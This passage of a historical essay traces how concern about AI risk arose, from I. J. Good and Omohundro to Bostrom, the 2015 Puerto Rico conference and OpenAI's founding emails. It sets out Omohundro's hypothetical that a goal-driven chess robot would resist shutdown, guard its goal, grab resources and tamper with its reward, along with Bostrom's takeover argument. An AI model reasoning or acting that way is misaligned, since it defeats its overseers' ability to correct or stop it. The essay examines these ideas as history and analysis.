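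Hinton, Sutskever and DeepMind's three founders all signed the letter, so people who had produced the new results were at least willing to support research on making AI beneficial. It's less clear that they worried about losing control of AI. Karnofsky's foundation wrote in an August 2015 overview that it didn't know how far the signatories meant to endorse that concern.

Russell was worried long before deep learning took off. The first edition of his textbook, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?", and he was already discussing the dangers of badly chosen rewards with GiveWell in February 2014. The Atari program gave him a vivid illustration of his longstanding concerns, and Quanta wrote that rapid advances had made them more urgent.

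Elon Musk came closest to naming a technical cause. In November 2014, two months before his $10 million donation, he wrote in a comment on the website Edge that progress was incredibly fast, and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could not know how fast. He expected a risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared, but its text survives in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, an online discussion. His spokespeople later confirmed that he had written it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

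Musk was an investor in DeepMind, so he may have seen work that others hadn't, but he named no particular result. When someone in the discussion asked what DeepMind was doing that might justify the warning, the reply cited published work, including its deep reinforcement learning. Musk also wrote that he had "never raised this issue until recent months" (Dataconomy, 2014). That timing fits the publication of *Superintelligence* that summer better than that of the Atari paper the previous December. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought at the time that the book had heavily influenced his comments (*Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*, 2014).

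Musk's concern may have started even earlier. In *The control key* (2023), Hassabis recalled visiting Musk's rocket factory after they met at a conference in 2012, and telling him to add AI to his list of threats to civilisation. If that's right, Musk heard the argument before DeepMind had its Atari result. But Hassabis was recalling this eleven years later, so the 2014 comment is better evidence of what Musk was thinking when he began to give money.

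Sam Altman's case fits least well with the idea that deep learning caused the concern. In early 2015, a few months before he proposed OpenAI to Musk, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the subject. But he thought there had been "little progress" in 40 years on the parts of machine intelligence that seemed really hard, and his first example was learning. He argued that progress might look slow and then suddenly become very fast, so he could be alarmed even if what programs had learned to do by then didn't impress him.

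## Which arguments, books and meetings came first?

By 2015, mathematicians, programmers and philosophers had been developing the case for AI risk, on and off, for fifty years. Their arguments didn't depend on any existing program.

### An explosion of intelligence

In 1965, I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires that such a machine is possible and that improvements don't run out early, but it doesn't depend on how the machine works.

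People who quoted Good often dropped his condition that the machine must be docile enough to control. Even Yudkowsky, who spent much of his career warning about the danger, ends his quotation just before that clause in a paper on the intelligence explosion. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the founders of AI research mostly expected machines to match people but didn't consider that machines might surpass them, or that the project might be risky.

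Bostrom had been interested in the subject since the 1990s. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, mainly by comparing estimates of the brain's processing power with the trend in computer hardware.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. The institute suspected that AI was mostly a software problem that needed new insight, and that faster chips wouldn't solve it. It considered robot rebellions science fiction, but worried that an indifferent AI might use the scarce resources people need to live for something else. Deep learning later owed much of its success to big datasets and fast chips, so it's hard to read the institute's worry as a forecast of deep learning, let alone a response to it.

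For years, few people with relevant credentials endorsed these arguments. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalled that a wide range of people he spoke to found the institute's views "wacky" and "silly". Its staff also seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well before anyone else, which probably hurt its credibility.

### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

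At a conference in Memphis on 3 March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could do harm. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

Suppose the robot's only goal is to win chess games. Omohundro thought that a powerful enough version would:

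- improve its own software and hardware, since a better algorithm pays off in every later game
- protect its goal, since a future version with a different goal would win fewer games
- avoid shutdown, since a robot that is off wins nothing
- acquire computers, energy and materials, since these help with almost any goal.

The robot doesn't need to hate or fear anyone for this to happen. Say it expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and that resisting shutdown would cost it 10 of them and work only 5% of the time. Resisting is then worth 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 games on average, and not resisting is worth 0. (These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds for most others.)

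Omohundro borrowed from economics a reason to expect a machine to be this consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles. According to a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann, an agent can avoid this sort of waste only by acting as if it gave every outcome a numerical score and maximised the expected score. A machine that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove its inconsistencies, so it would increasingly behave this way.

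Omohundro also considered reward tampering. If the robot's goal is to increase an internal counter of games won, the easiest way is to change the counter directly, without playing chess. He thought designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal as events in the world. That is hard to do, and seven years later Russell still saw tampering as a serious difficulty.

The argument applies only to machines that can model themselves and act in the wider world. AlphaGo chose moves for their expected result, but it could only place stones, so it had no way to protect itself or acquire anything.

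Omohundro had expected people to agree that this was a problem and start designing around it. He recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that audience members instead stood up, "red in the face", and screamed at him.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book came out in July 2014. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traced it to ideas that he had encountered about two decades earlier. Its contribution was to put the pieces together carefully. Drawing on the review by Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, the central argument goes roughly like this:

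1. There is a fairly good chance that people will build human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century.
2. Machines have large advantages over brains, because people can copy them, edit them and give them more memory and processing power. Much greater intelligence could therefore follow, perhaps quickly.
3. If it comes quickly, one project could get so far ahead of the others that its system could achieve its goals on a global scale.
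4. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"), so a very intelligent machine won't automatically have good goals.
5. Almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself, protect its goal and acquire resources (the "instrumental convergence thesis").
6. It is very hard to specify a goal that is safe for such a machine to pursue. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI with instructions to keep people "safe and happy", which might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.
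7. So unless designers solve this problem first, the likely result is catastrophe.

For the second step Bostrom used a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose recalcitrance stays at 10 and human developers supply 1 unit of effort a year. A system that starts at an intelligence of 1 gains 0.1 a year and reaches 6 after fifty years. If the system instead does the work itself, with effort equal to its intelligence, its intelligence grows by 10% a year and reaches about 117 after fifty years. Bostrom's "crossover point" is the stage at which the system takes over most of the work.

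The critics Brundage discusses each doubted a different part of this argument. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep-learning researcher, suspected that recalcitrance would rise steeply. He suggested that growing complexity might limit intelligence, which could also explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Katja Grace, a MIRI researcher, questioned the role of effort because she found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it progress much faster. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could pull ahead, because he thought of intelligence as a large collection of separate mental tools, with no single place to improve it.

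These are good objections to the idea of a sudden takeover by one machine. They are much weaker against steps 4 to 6, which would still be a problem if many systems became very capable over several decades.

### What the book took from the AI of its day

Only the first step depends much on the state of AI, and Bostrom based it partly on surveys, not on a recent breakthrough. As Karnofsky summarised the surveys, many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines that could do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years. Bostrom was still wary of forecasts, because people had usually predicted human-level AI in about twenty years ever since the 1940s.

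The first chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* surveys what AI could do. It covers applications such as hearing aids, route-finders, translation, face recognition and financial trading (Grace, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, 2014), and has a section on board games. Bostrom concluded that board games and other tasks that look intellectually demanding had turned out to be easy for machines, while recognising everyday objects had turned out to be hard. A reader who took this seriously would have had little reason to worry more when a program won at Go, and more reason to notice the ImageNet results.

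### How AI researchers reacted

When Karnofsky skimmed the book before publication, he thought its message was much the same as MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Friends in machine learning also told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that most researchers had not thought about the argument, rather than that they had found a flaw in it.

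Many people still dismissed concerns about AI risk. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Other critics pointed to the limits of existing programs. Brundage replied that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was close, and that if making it safe is hard enough, serious research is worth starting decades ahead.

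This answers the complaint that the danger is too far away, but Ng's comparison also suggests that it's hard to do anything useful about a problem so early. Bostrom's supporters had little to cite in reply, and Brundage admitted that none of the book's better solutions was detailed enough to implement soon.

More criticism appeared in a discussion on the website Edge. Russell replied there that many critics had missed the strongest argument, which was about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective. He said they had argued instead against conscious machines with negative emotions. Karnofsky agreed and found the critics largely unconvincing. He also noticed that none of them used his own main objection, that people could build advanced AI as a tool that gives answers rather than an agent that acts.

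### A weekend in Puerto Rico

Omohundro had given his talk to a small conference on human-level AI. Less than seven years later, from 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought some of the most prominent people in the field to San Juan for a meeting on the subject, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided funding.

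The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee. They included all three founders of DeepMind, Russell, and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, who was director of research at Google. Two other members, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, had chaired an earlier panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. The rest were the AI researchers Francesca Rossi and Murray Shanahan, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders.

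About 80 people appear in the group photograph, including Musk, Ilya Sutskever, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others who had worried about AI for years. Google's general counsel also attended. The organisers barred journalists and forbade participants to share what others said without permission, so that people could be candid.

The programme covered much more than extinction, with sessions on jobs and the economy, on how and when people might create human-level AI (Hassabis was among the speakers), and on law and ethics. On Sunday afternoon Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The panel included Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015) described it as remarkable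 that someone of Musk's stature had addressed a conference on AI ethics, since the subject was "long the domain of obscure academics".

### A letter almost anyone could sign

The open letter followed on 11 January, with just over 70 signatures at first, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). By the time *AI Magazine* printed it later that year, nearly 7,000 people had signed.

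The letter is very mild. The Future of Life Institute asked for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and for attention to "potential pitfalls". The words "risk", "danger" and "superintelligence" don't appear in it. People worried about self-driving cars could sign it, as could people worried about human extinction. The organisers probably kept it broad on purpose, since they had just given three hours of the conference to the intelligence explosion and then left it out of the letter. They put loss of control in the attached research document, as one topic among many.

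Bengio signed, although he doubted that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense was possible. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed. Supporting research on AI safety had become respectable, even for people who didn't accept Bostrom's argument.

Karnofsky counted the letter as a reason for concern whether or not the signatories meant to support work on loss of control. If they did, experts had endorsed that work. If they didn't, the people best placed to examine the problem weren't examining it. His reasoning is a bit convenient, but it isn't circular, because public disclaimers from the signatories would have counted against it.

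### Musk's money and the grants

On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. His stated reason was the letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote that seeing this agreement had moved Musk to give. But Kumar was writing for the institute, which had an interest in stressing its letter's influence, and Musk had already been warning about AI for months. The letter and conference probably explain the timing and recipient of his gift better than they explain his worry about AI.

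The institute invited proposals and received about 300. (Kumar gives "nearly 300" applicants, while the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives "over 300".) On 1 July the institute announced 37 awards worth about $7 million, funding roughly one applicant in eight. Up to $6 million came from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the total at $6.5 million.

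The biggest award was $1.5 million for the joint Oxford and Cambridge policy centre (Future of Life Institute, *$11M AI safety research program launched*). The other awards averaged about $150,000. AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI might arrive, got $49,310, enough for a part-time researcher for a year (Grace, *New funding for AI Impacts*, 2015).

The topics were as varied as the letter:

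- Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each led a project on how machines could learn what people want. Evans planned to allow for the fact that people procrastinate and make mistakes, so their choices don't always reveal their preferences.
- Benja Fallenstein of MIRI would build simplified models of a machine that doesn't resist correction, which is the problem of Omohundro's chess robot.
- Tom Dietterich, president of AAAI, wanted systems to recognise unfamiliar situations, act cautiously and ask people for help.
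- Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon would work on AI that explains its decisions.
- Other researchers would study autonomous weapons, legal liability and the effects of AI on the economy.

Dietterich's position was typical among the mainstream researchers who took part. He had spoken on a panel in Puerto Rico, signed the letter and won a grant, and he welcomed the programme on behalf of AAAI. But Etopia News (2015) reported that he also complained about what he saw as misconceptions in press coverage of AI's dangers.

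Some applicants to the round weren't sure what kinds of research were eligible. The organisers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners.

Deep learning featured less in the programme's research than one would expect if it had inspired the programme. One project on machine ethics mentioned Atari games as an example of recent progress. But Owen Cotton-Barratt's project, on how to divide effort between near-term and long-term safety research, started from the expectation that superintelligent systems would not use the architectures of 2015.

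### Could it have happened without deep learning?

Good, Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about what a sufficiently capable machine would do, so their arguments didn't depend on any particular machine existing. It's harder to say whether the AI researchers would have come to the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico without the recent progress in AI.

At least four of the eleven committee members were interested in AI risk well before 2012. Horvitz and Selman's AAAI panel met in 2008 and 2009, Legg had worked on theoretical models of superintelligent machines as a doctoral student, and Russell had raised the question in his 1994 textbook. Tallinn, one of the main funders, had made his money from Skype. These people were enough for a serious meeting of some kind.

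Timing also counts against deep learning as the main cause. When Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, after AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest, he had the impression that people in machine learning were still uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it. The mood had changed by the January 2015 conference. In the meantime, *Superintelligence* had come out, and the conference organisers had offered researchers a private meeting with respectable hosts and a broad agenda. Karnofsky attributed his own change of mind mainly to the book's reception and the conference, and listed deep learning among the lesser reasons.

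On the other side, an explainer on the news site Pressenza credited recent breakthroughs with making many experts take superintelligence seriously, and reported that most AI researchers at the conference expected human-level AI before 2060. But people had made more optimistic forecasts without deep learning. Bostrom's 1998 paper argued for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033, and since the 1940s people had been predicting human-level AI within about twenty years.

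Deep learning probably had its largest effect through companies. It was a large part of why Google wanted DeepMind, and without it Google might not have employed three of the organisers or sent its general counsel to the conference. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio would have been much less famous, and their signatures would have mattered less. Musk said that he gave because leading researchers had signed. Without deep learning there would probably still have been a conference and a letter, but the $10 million might have been harder to raise.

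## Why was OpenAI founded?

Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the emails in which he and Sam Altman planned the organization. They are unusually good evidence of the founders' reasons. Both men worried that Google would end up controlling advanced AI, and that advanced AI might be dangerous whoever controlled it. At the 2026 trial, Musk gave a more personal reason, an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page. The emails support the two general worries much better than they support the story about Page.

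### From regulation to a laboratory

*Technology predictions*, Altman's list of confident forecasts that turned out to be wrong, included the view of "many otherwise smart people" in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was a ridiculous idea. Early that year, in the second half of his essay on machine intelligence, Altman asked the United States and every other government to regulate its development. Regulators would watch the groups working on it, require safeguards such as keeping the software on computers with no outside connection, and fund safety research. He hoped this would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", since he thought a lot would depend on what happened with the first superhuman machine.

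In the first half of the essay, Altman saw little progress on learning, but a footnote shows that deep learning had impressed him more than this suggests. He wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning had done better than he expected, citing photograph captioning and beating people at video games. "I am always surprised how unimpressed most people seem with these results," he wrote. But he mentioned these results only to help readers guess when superhuman machines might arrive, which he thought was probably still decades away. His reasons for fearing such machines were close to Bostrom's. He thanked Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and the AI researcher Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts, so he was already in touch with people who took AI risk seriously.

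By 25 May Altman had moved from proposing to regulate AI to proposing to build it. He wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a laboratory whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, while its researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. The obvious weakness in this argument is that a second laboratory might not develop AI before Google, and might only make Google work faster.

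The idea was probably a little older than the email. Brockman recalled in *My path to OpenAI* that he asked Altman for advice before leaving the payments company Stripe, and that Altman told him Y Combinator had been thinking about starting an AI laboratory. After leaving, Brockman studied deep learning and entered machine-learning contests until Altman contacted him again in June. When Brockman asked what the laboratory was for, Altman said, "To build safe human-level AI".

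On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan for the laboratory, and Musk approved it the same day. The mission was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Altman proposed five people to govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funded Open Philanthropy. They would decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what was good for the world. To reduce conflicts of interest, the researchers' financial rewards wouldn't depend on what they built. Altman was also preparing a public letter on regulation, but thought it better to release it once the laboratory was running.

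About a month after Brockman's call with Altman, a group met for dinner in Menlo Park. It included Altman, Musk, Brockman, Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, and the researchers Chris Olah and Paul Christiano. According to Brockman, they discussed how far off human-level AI was and what kind of organisation could make it beneficial. They agreed that it should be a non-profit, so that nothing would compete with its mission, and that it had to do leading research itself. They weren't sure they could recruit the best researchers to a new laboratory, but concluded it was "not obviously impossible". Brockman volunteered to work on it full time.

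By his own account, Brockman also wanted to build AI, which he called his life goal. He thought the time was right because of deep learning, and his examples were image recognition, speech recognition, realistic generated pictures, and a phone app that translated text through the camera.

### Musk loses DeepMind

Musk had a more specific reason to worry about Google. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by his biographer Isaacson (2023), reports that he invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work after Hassabis warned him about AI in 2012. A few weeks later he described the company to Page, according to *The control key*, another printing of Isaacson's account. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, suggests that Musk's boasting about his investment helped prompt Google to buy the company.

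Musk tried to prevent DeepMind's sale to Google. Fortune (2023), drawing on Isaacson, reports that he told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Mallaby adds that Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014 and was still bitter about the rejection a year later. The *Book review* says that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

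*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) puts Google's offer at $650 million. Besides the ethics board, Google accepted a second condition from DeepMind's founders, a ban on military use of the technology. Musk made money on the sale, but he could no longer follow DeepMind's work as an investor.

Musk had tried and failed to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind sixteen months before Altman emailed him to propose that someone other than Google should build AI first. Altman may have chosen that argument partly because he expected Musk to like it, so the email is slightly better evidence of Musk's motives than of Altman's.

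Isaacson emphasises Musk's fear for humanity and his friendship with Page, while Mallaby emphasises Musk's failed bid and what Hassabis saw as a betrayal. Isaacson had interviewed Musk and Mallaby had interviewed Hassabis, so each book's emphasis suits its main source. But the two accounts are compatible, and in both DeepMind is central well before AlphaGo played a professional.

### The quarrel with Page

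On 28 April 2026, Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). According to Musk, he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, 2026).

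Several sources describe the quarrel, but they disagree about its date. *The control key* places a passionate argument about AI at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place the insult at his 44th birthday party, also in Napa Valley, in July 2015. Musk's testimony also put it in 2015. The two men may well have had the same argument at more than one party, since Isaacson describes Musk bringing up the subject "almost obsessively" when he stayed at Page's house.

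The insult is not a good explanation of why OpenAI was founded, whichever date is right. If it happened in 2013, it could help explain why Musk opposed the sale of DeepMind, but not why he did nothing about a new laboratory until Altman wrote to him in May 2015. If it happened in July 2015, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. Even a party on his 44th birthday, 28 June, would have been four days after he agreed.

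A quarrel in July could still have made Musk more committed. In June, he agreed to a small laboratory in a spare Y Combinator building. By November, he was offering to cover whatever part of a billion dollars other donors didn't provide. Metz and colleagues report that Musk called the insult "the last straw", which fits the idea that it increased his commitment better than the claim that OpenAI exists because of it.

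Musk and Page's friendship seems to have ended partly because of OpenAI. Musk testified that Page refused to ever speak to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever from Google, and Fortune also describes the recruitment as the breaking point. Metz and colleagues instead say the two stopped speaking soon after the party.

Some of Musk's other testimony seems to conflict with the emails. "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people," he told the court. But in the emails Altman proposes the laboratory and Musk replies that it is "Probably worth a conversation". Musk also said that he chose a non-profit as the opposite of Google. But on 20 November 2015 he suggested that an ordinary corporation with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) cites this as evidence that he questioned the non-profit form. The email partly supports that claim, but in another email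 that month he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", an American tax term for a charity.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) judged that three days of questions had cast some doubt on Musk's version of events. OpenAI's lawyers said he had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle, but that concerns why he sued and has little bearing on why OpenAI was founded in 2015. The case ended on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so no court decided whose account was right.

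### The opposite of DeepMind

The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists a November 2015 email exchange in which Musk, a funder of the laboratory, suggested calling it "Freemind". He wanted a name that suggested AI anyone could use, in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", a reference to the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone else. Musk was objecting to concentrated power, and he could have made the same objection whether or not DeepMind's programs could play Go.

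Musk also believed that AI was dangerous in itself. In the same exchange he called it "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" and wrote that "action should follow belief", even if that left less time for SpaceX and Tesla. In October, Altman had proposed a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November, Altman wanted the bylaws to require the directors' consent before the laboratory released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk also wanted control over the laboratory's direction, and replied to the October plan that he didn't want to fund something that went the wrong way.

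These two worries can lead to different policies. If the main danger is that one company will own AI, it makes sense to build a competitor and share the results. If the main danger is that nobody knows how to control a very capable machine, a competitor helps only if it is more careful than its rival. The founders mostly treated the two as one problem. Altman said that a future in which many people have AI "seems the safest".

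Competition with Google and Facebook also determined how much funding OpenAI announced. On 22 November Musk told Brockman that they needed to announce much more than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside what those companies were spending, and proposed $1 billion. OpenAI (2015) announced that figure on 11 December but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Its tax return for 2016 shows revenue of about $13 million and 52 employees.

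OpenAI's December 2015 announcement mentions board games as a warning against reading too much into them. OpenAI wrote that people once thought solving tasks such as chess would lead to human-level intelligence, but the solutions turned out to be much less general than they had hoped. Deep learning was a different kind of "surprise" because one technique worked on so many problems. OpenAI seems to have reached this view without waiting for a Go program to confirm it.

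### Could the founders have known about AlphaGo?

News of DeepMind's progress could have reached the founders in at least two ways. One was through Sutskever, who worked at Google and co-authored the *Nature* paper on AlphaGo. Another was a paper on training a deep network to choose Go moves, which Sutskever and members of the AlphaGo team published in December 2014. Anyone who followed the field could have known from it, five months before Altman's email, that the approach was promising.

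Sutskever was at the Menlo Park dinner, and Brockman remembered him as the technical expert who could explain what current systems could and couldn't do. He could have discussed Go, but Brockman's account mentions the game only in a footnote, where Sutskever defines deep learning and gives turning "go boards to good moves" as one example of what it can do. Brockman wrote the account about a year after leaving Stripe, when AlphaGo was probably already famous, so we can't tell from the footnote whether Sutskever discussed Go at the dinner.

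The other route was DeepMind's new ethics board, which first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX, according to Metz and colleagues. Musk attended, as did the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who later helped fund OpenAI. Mallaby writes that both men listened to DeepMind's plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. The meeting took place about seven weeks before Fan Hui played AlphaGo. It would be surprising if DeepMind had described its plans without mentioning Go, but neither Metz and colleagues nor the extracts from Mallaby describe what it presented.

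This is the best case for private knowledge, but it can't explain the founding, because Altman and Musk had agreed on their plan seven weeks before the meeting. It might help explain why Musk became much more generous between June and November. His quarrel with Page might also help explain that, as might his calls with Brockman, who had by then assembled a team that Musk called "great". In his emails from those months, Musk cites Google's money and DeepMind's approach as reasons for urgency, but not any particular program.

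### The objection that openness was dangerous

Six days after the announcement, the blog Slate Star Codex published a long criticism, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). It described an imaginary atomic bomb that any household could build but that would blow up half the world if the builder made a mistake. In the story, intellectual and financial elites worry that one country might monopolise the weapon, so they post instructions to everyone, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week. Sharing a technology widely prevents a monopoly, but if the technology is prone to accidents, sharing it also increases the number of people who can cause one.

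Hassabis sent Musk a link to the post on 2 January 2016. He wrote that releasing AI openly was no "panacea" for safety, that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous", and that he'd like to hear Musk's counter-arguments. (The sender's name is blacked out in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but The Verge identifies him from the trial exhibit.)

Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He took the post to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves very suddenly, and to argue that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He didn't dispute this, and wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI gets closer. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit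 from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered his email with "Yup".

This is a fairly good reply to the blog post, because it concedes the point for the period when openness would be most dangerous. It is a weaker defence of OpenAI's public statement three weeks earlier that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share its patents with the world. Brockman came closer to the private position in March, when he told *Wired*'s fact checker that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later. He also argued that many AI agents of about the same ability could keep any one bad actor in check. The bomb story is a direct objection to this claim, because other people's bombs don't protect anyone from an accident.

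Sutskever's reply also doesn't mention the race between OpenAI and DeepMind. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best AI developers together in a single team, like the Manhattan Project, so that they could be careful without worrying about rivals. Altman had also compared his project to the Manhattan Project in his first email to Musk, but a second such project in the same field meant a race. Mallaby compares OpenAI's founding to the Fall of Man for people who believed in Hassabis's plan.

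Hassabis ran the team that was ahead, so his preference for a single team served his own interests. There was also a lot of competition before OpenAI. In 2012 Google paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, after an auction in which Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu also bid (Metz and colleagues). Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, although his reviewer isn't convinced. OpenAI probably made an existing race worse. DeepMind was preparing counteroffers to OpenAI's staff on the day of the launch, and within ten weeks Musk was demanding results fast enough to impress "key talent around the world".

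### After the *Nature* paper

Musk sounded more anxious in his emails in February 2016, a few weeks after DeepMind published its result. On 19 February he guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant in six to nine months. Sutskever was calmer. He thought nobody could build human-level AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and that computers mattered less than the people who might have those ideas. Two passages are blacked out in the public copy of Musk's email, so he may have mentioned AlphaGo there.

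When Musk said on 22 February to pay more, he was answering Brockman, who had asked the day before how to handle OpenAI's first job offers since the launch and had listed what other companies were paying. Ian Goodfellow at Google was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. A researcher at Facebook was getting $800,000. OpenAI was offering new people $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. DeepMind's offer to one of the founding team, $250,000, was among the lowest on the list. So OpenAI would have had to decide what to pay researchers that month even if AlphaGo had lost to Fan Hui. But Musk's answer was about DeepMind. He said OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

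The budget grew too. In an exchange that began the same month, Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more than he had planned for, because of salaries in the field and "the speed at which you want to grow". Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, Altman $10 million a year, and other donors $5 million a year, for a total of $105 million. This was a small part of the billion dollars already announced, so what changed was how fast OpenAI would spend. AlphaGo is a plausible reason for Musk's hurry, and this is the strongest evidence that AlphaGo affected OpenAI at all.

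The match in Seoul had less effect on the emails than the *Nature* paper may have had. On 27 April, six weeks after Lee Sedol's defeat, Musk's staff asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". Musk wrote that a powerful technology is always a double-edged sword. His recent example was Microsoft's chatbot, which had quickly "turned incredibly negative". He didn't mention AlphaGo. He wrote that the wise course was to prevent any one company or person from controlling AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

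The rivalry with DeepMind lasted much longer than the news about Go. In December 2016 Musk complained that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and said that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake. In a September 2017 message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sutskever and Brockman reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI (artificial general intelligence) dictatorship". They shared his concern that Hassabis could create one, but told him that his own demands for control risked the same thing.

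By then OpenAI had its own success in game-playing. Its 2017 tax return reports that reinforcement learning could beat the world's best players at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2. A laboratory trying to match AlphaGo might well choose such a project, but so might one inspired by the Atari results Altman had admired in early 2015.

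## Why did Open Philanthropy begin to fund work on AI risk?

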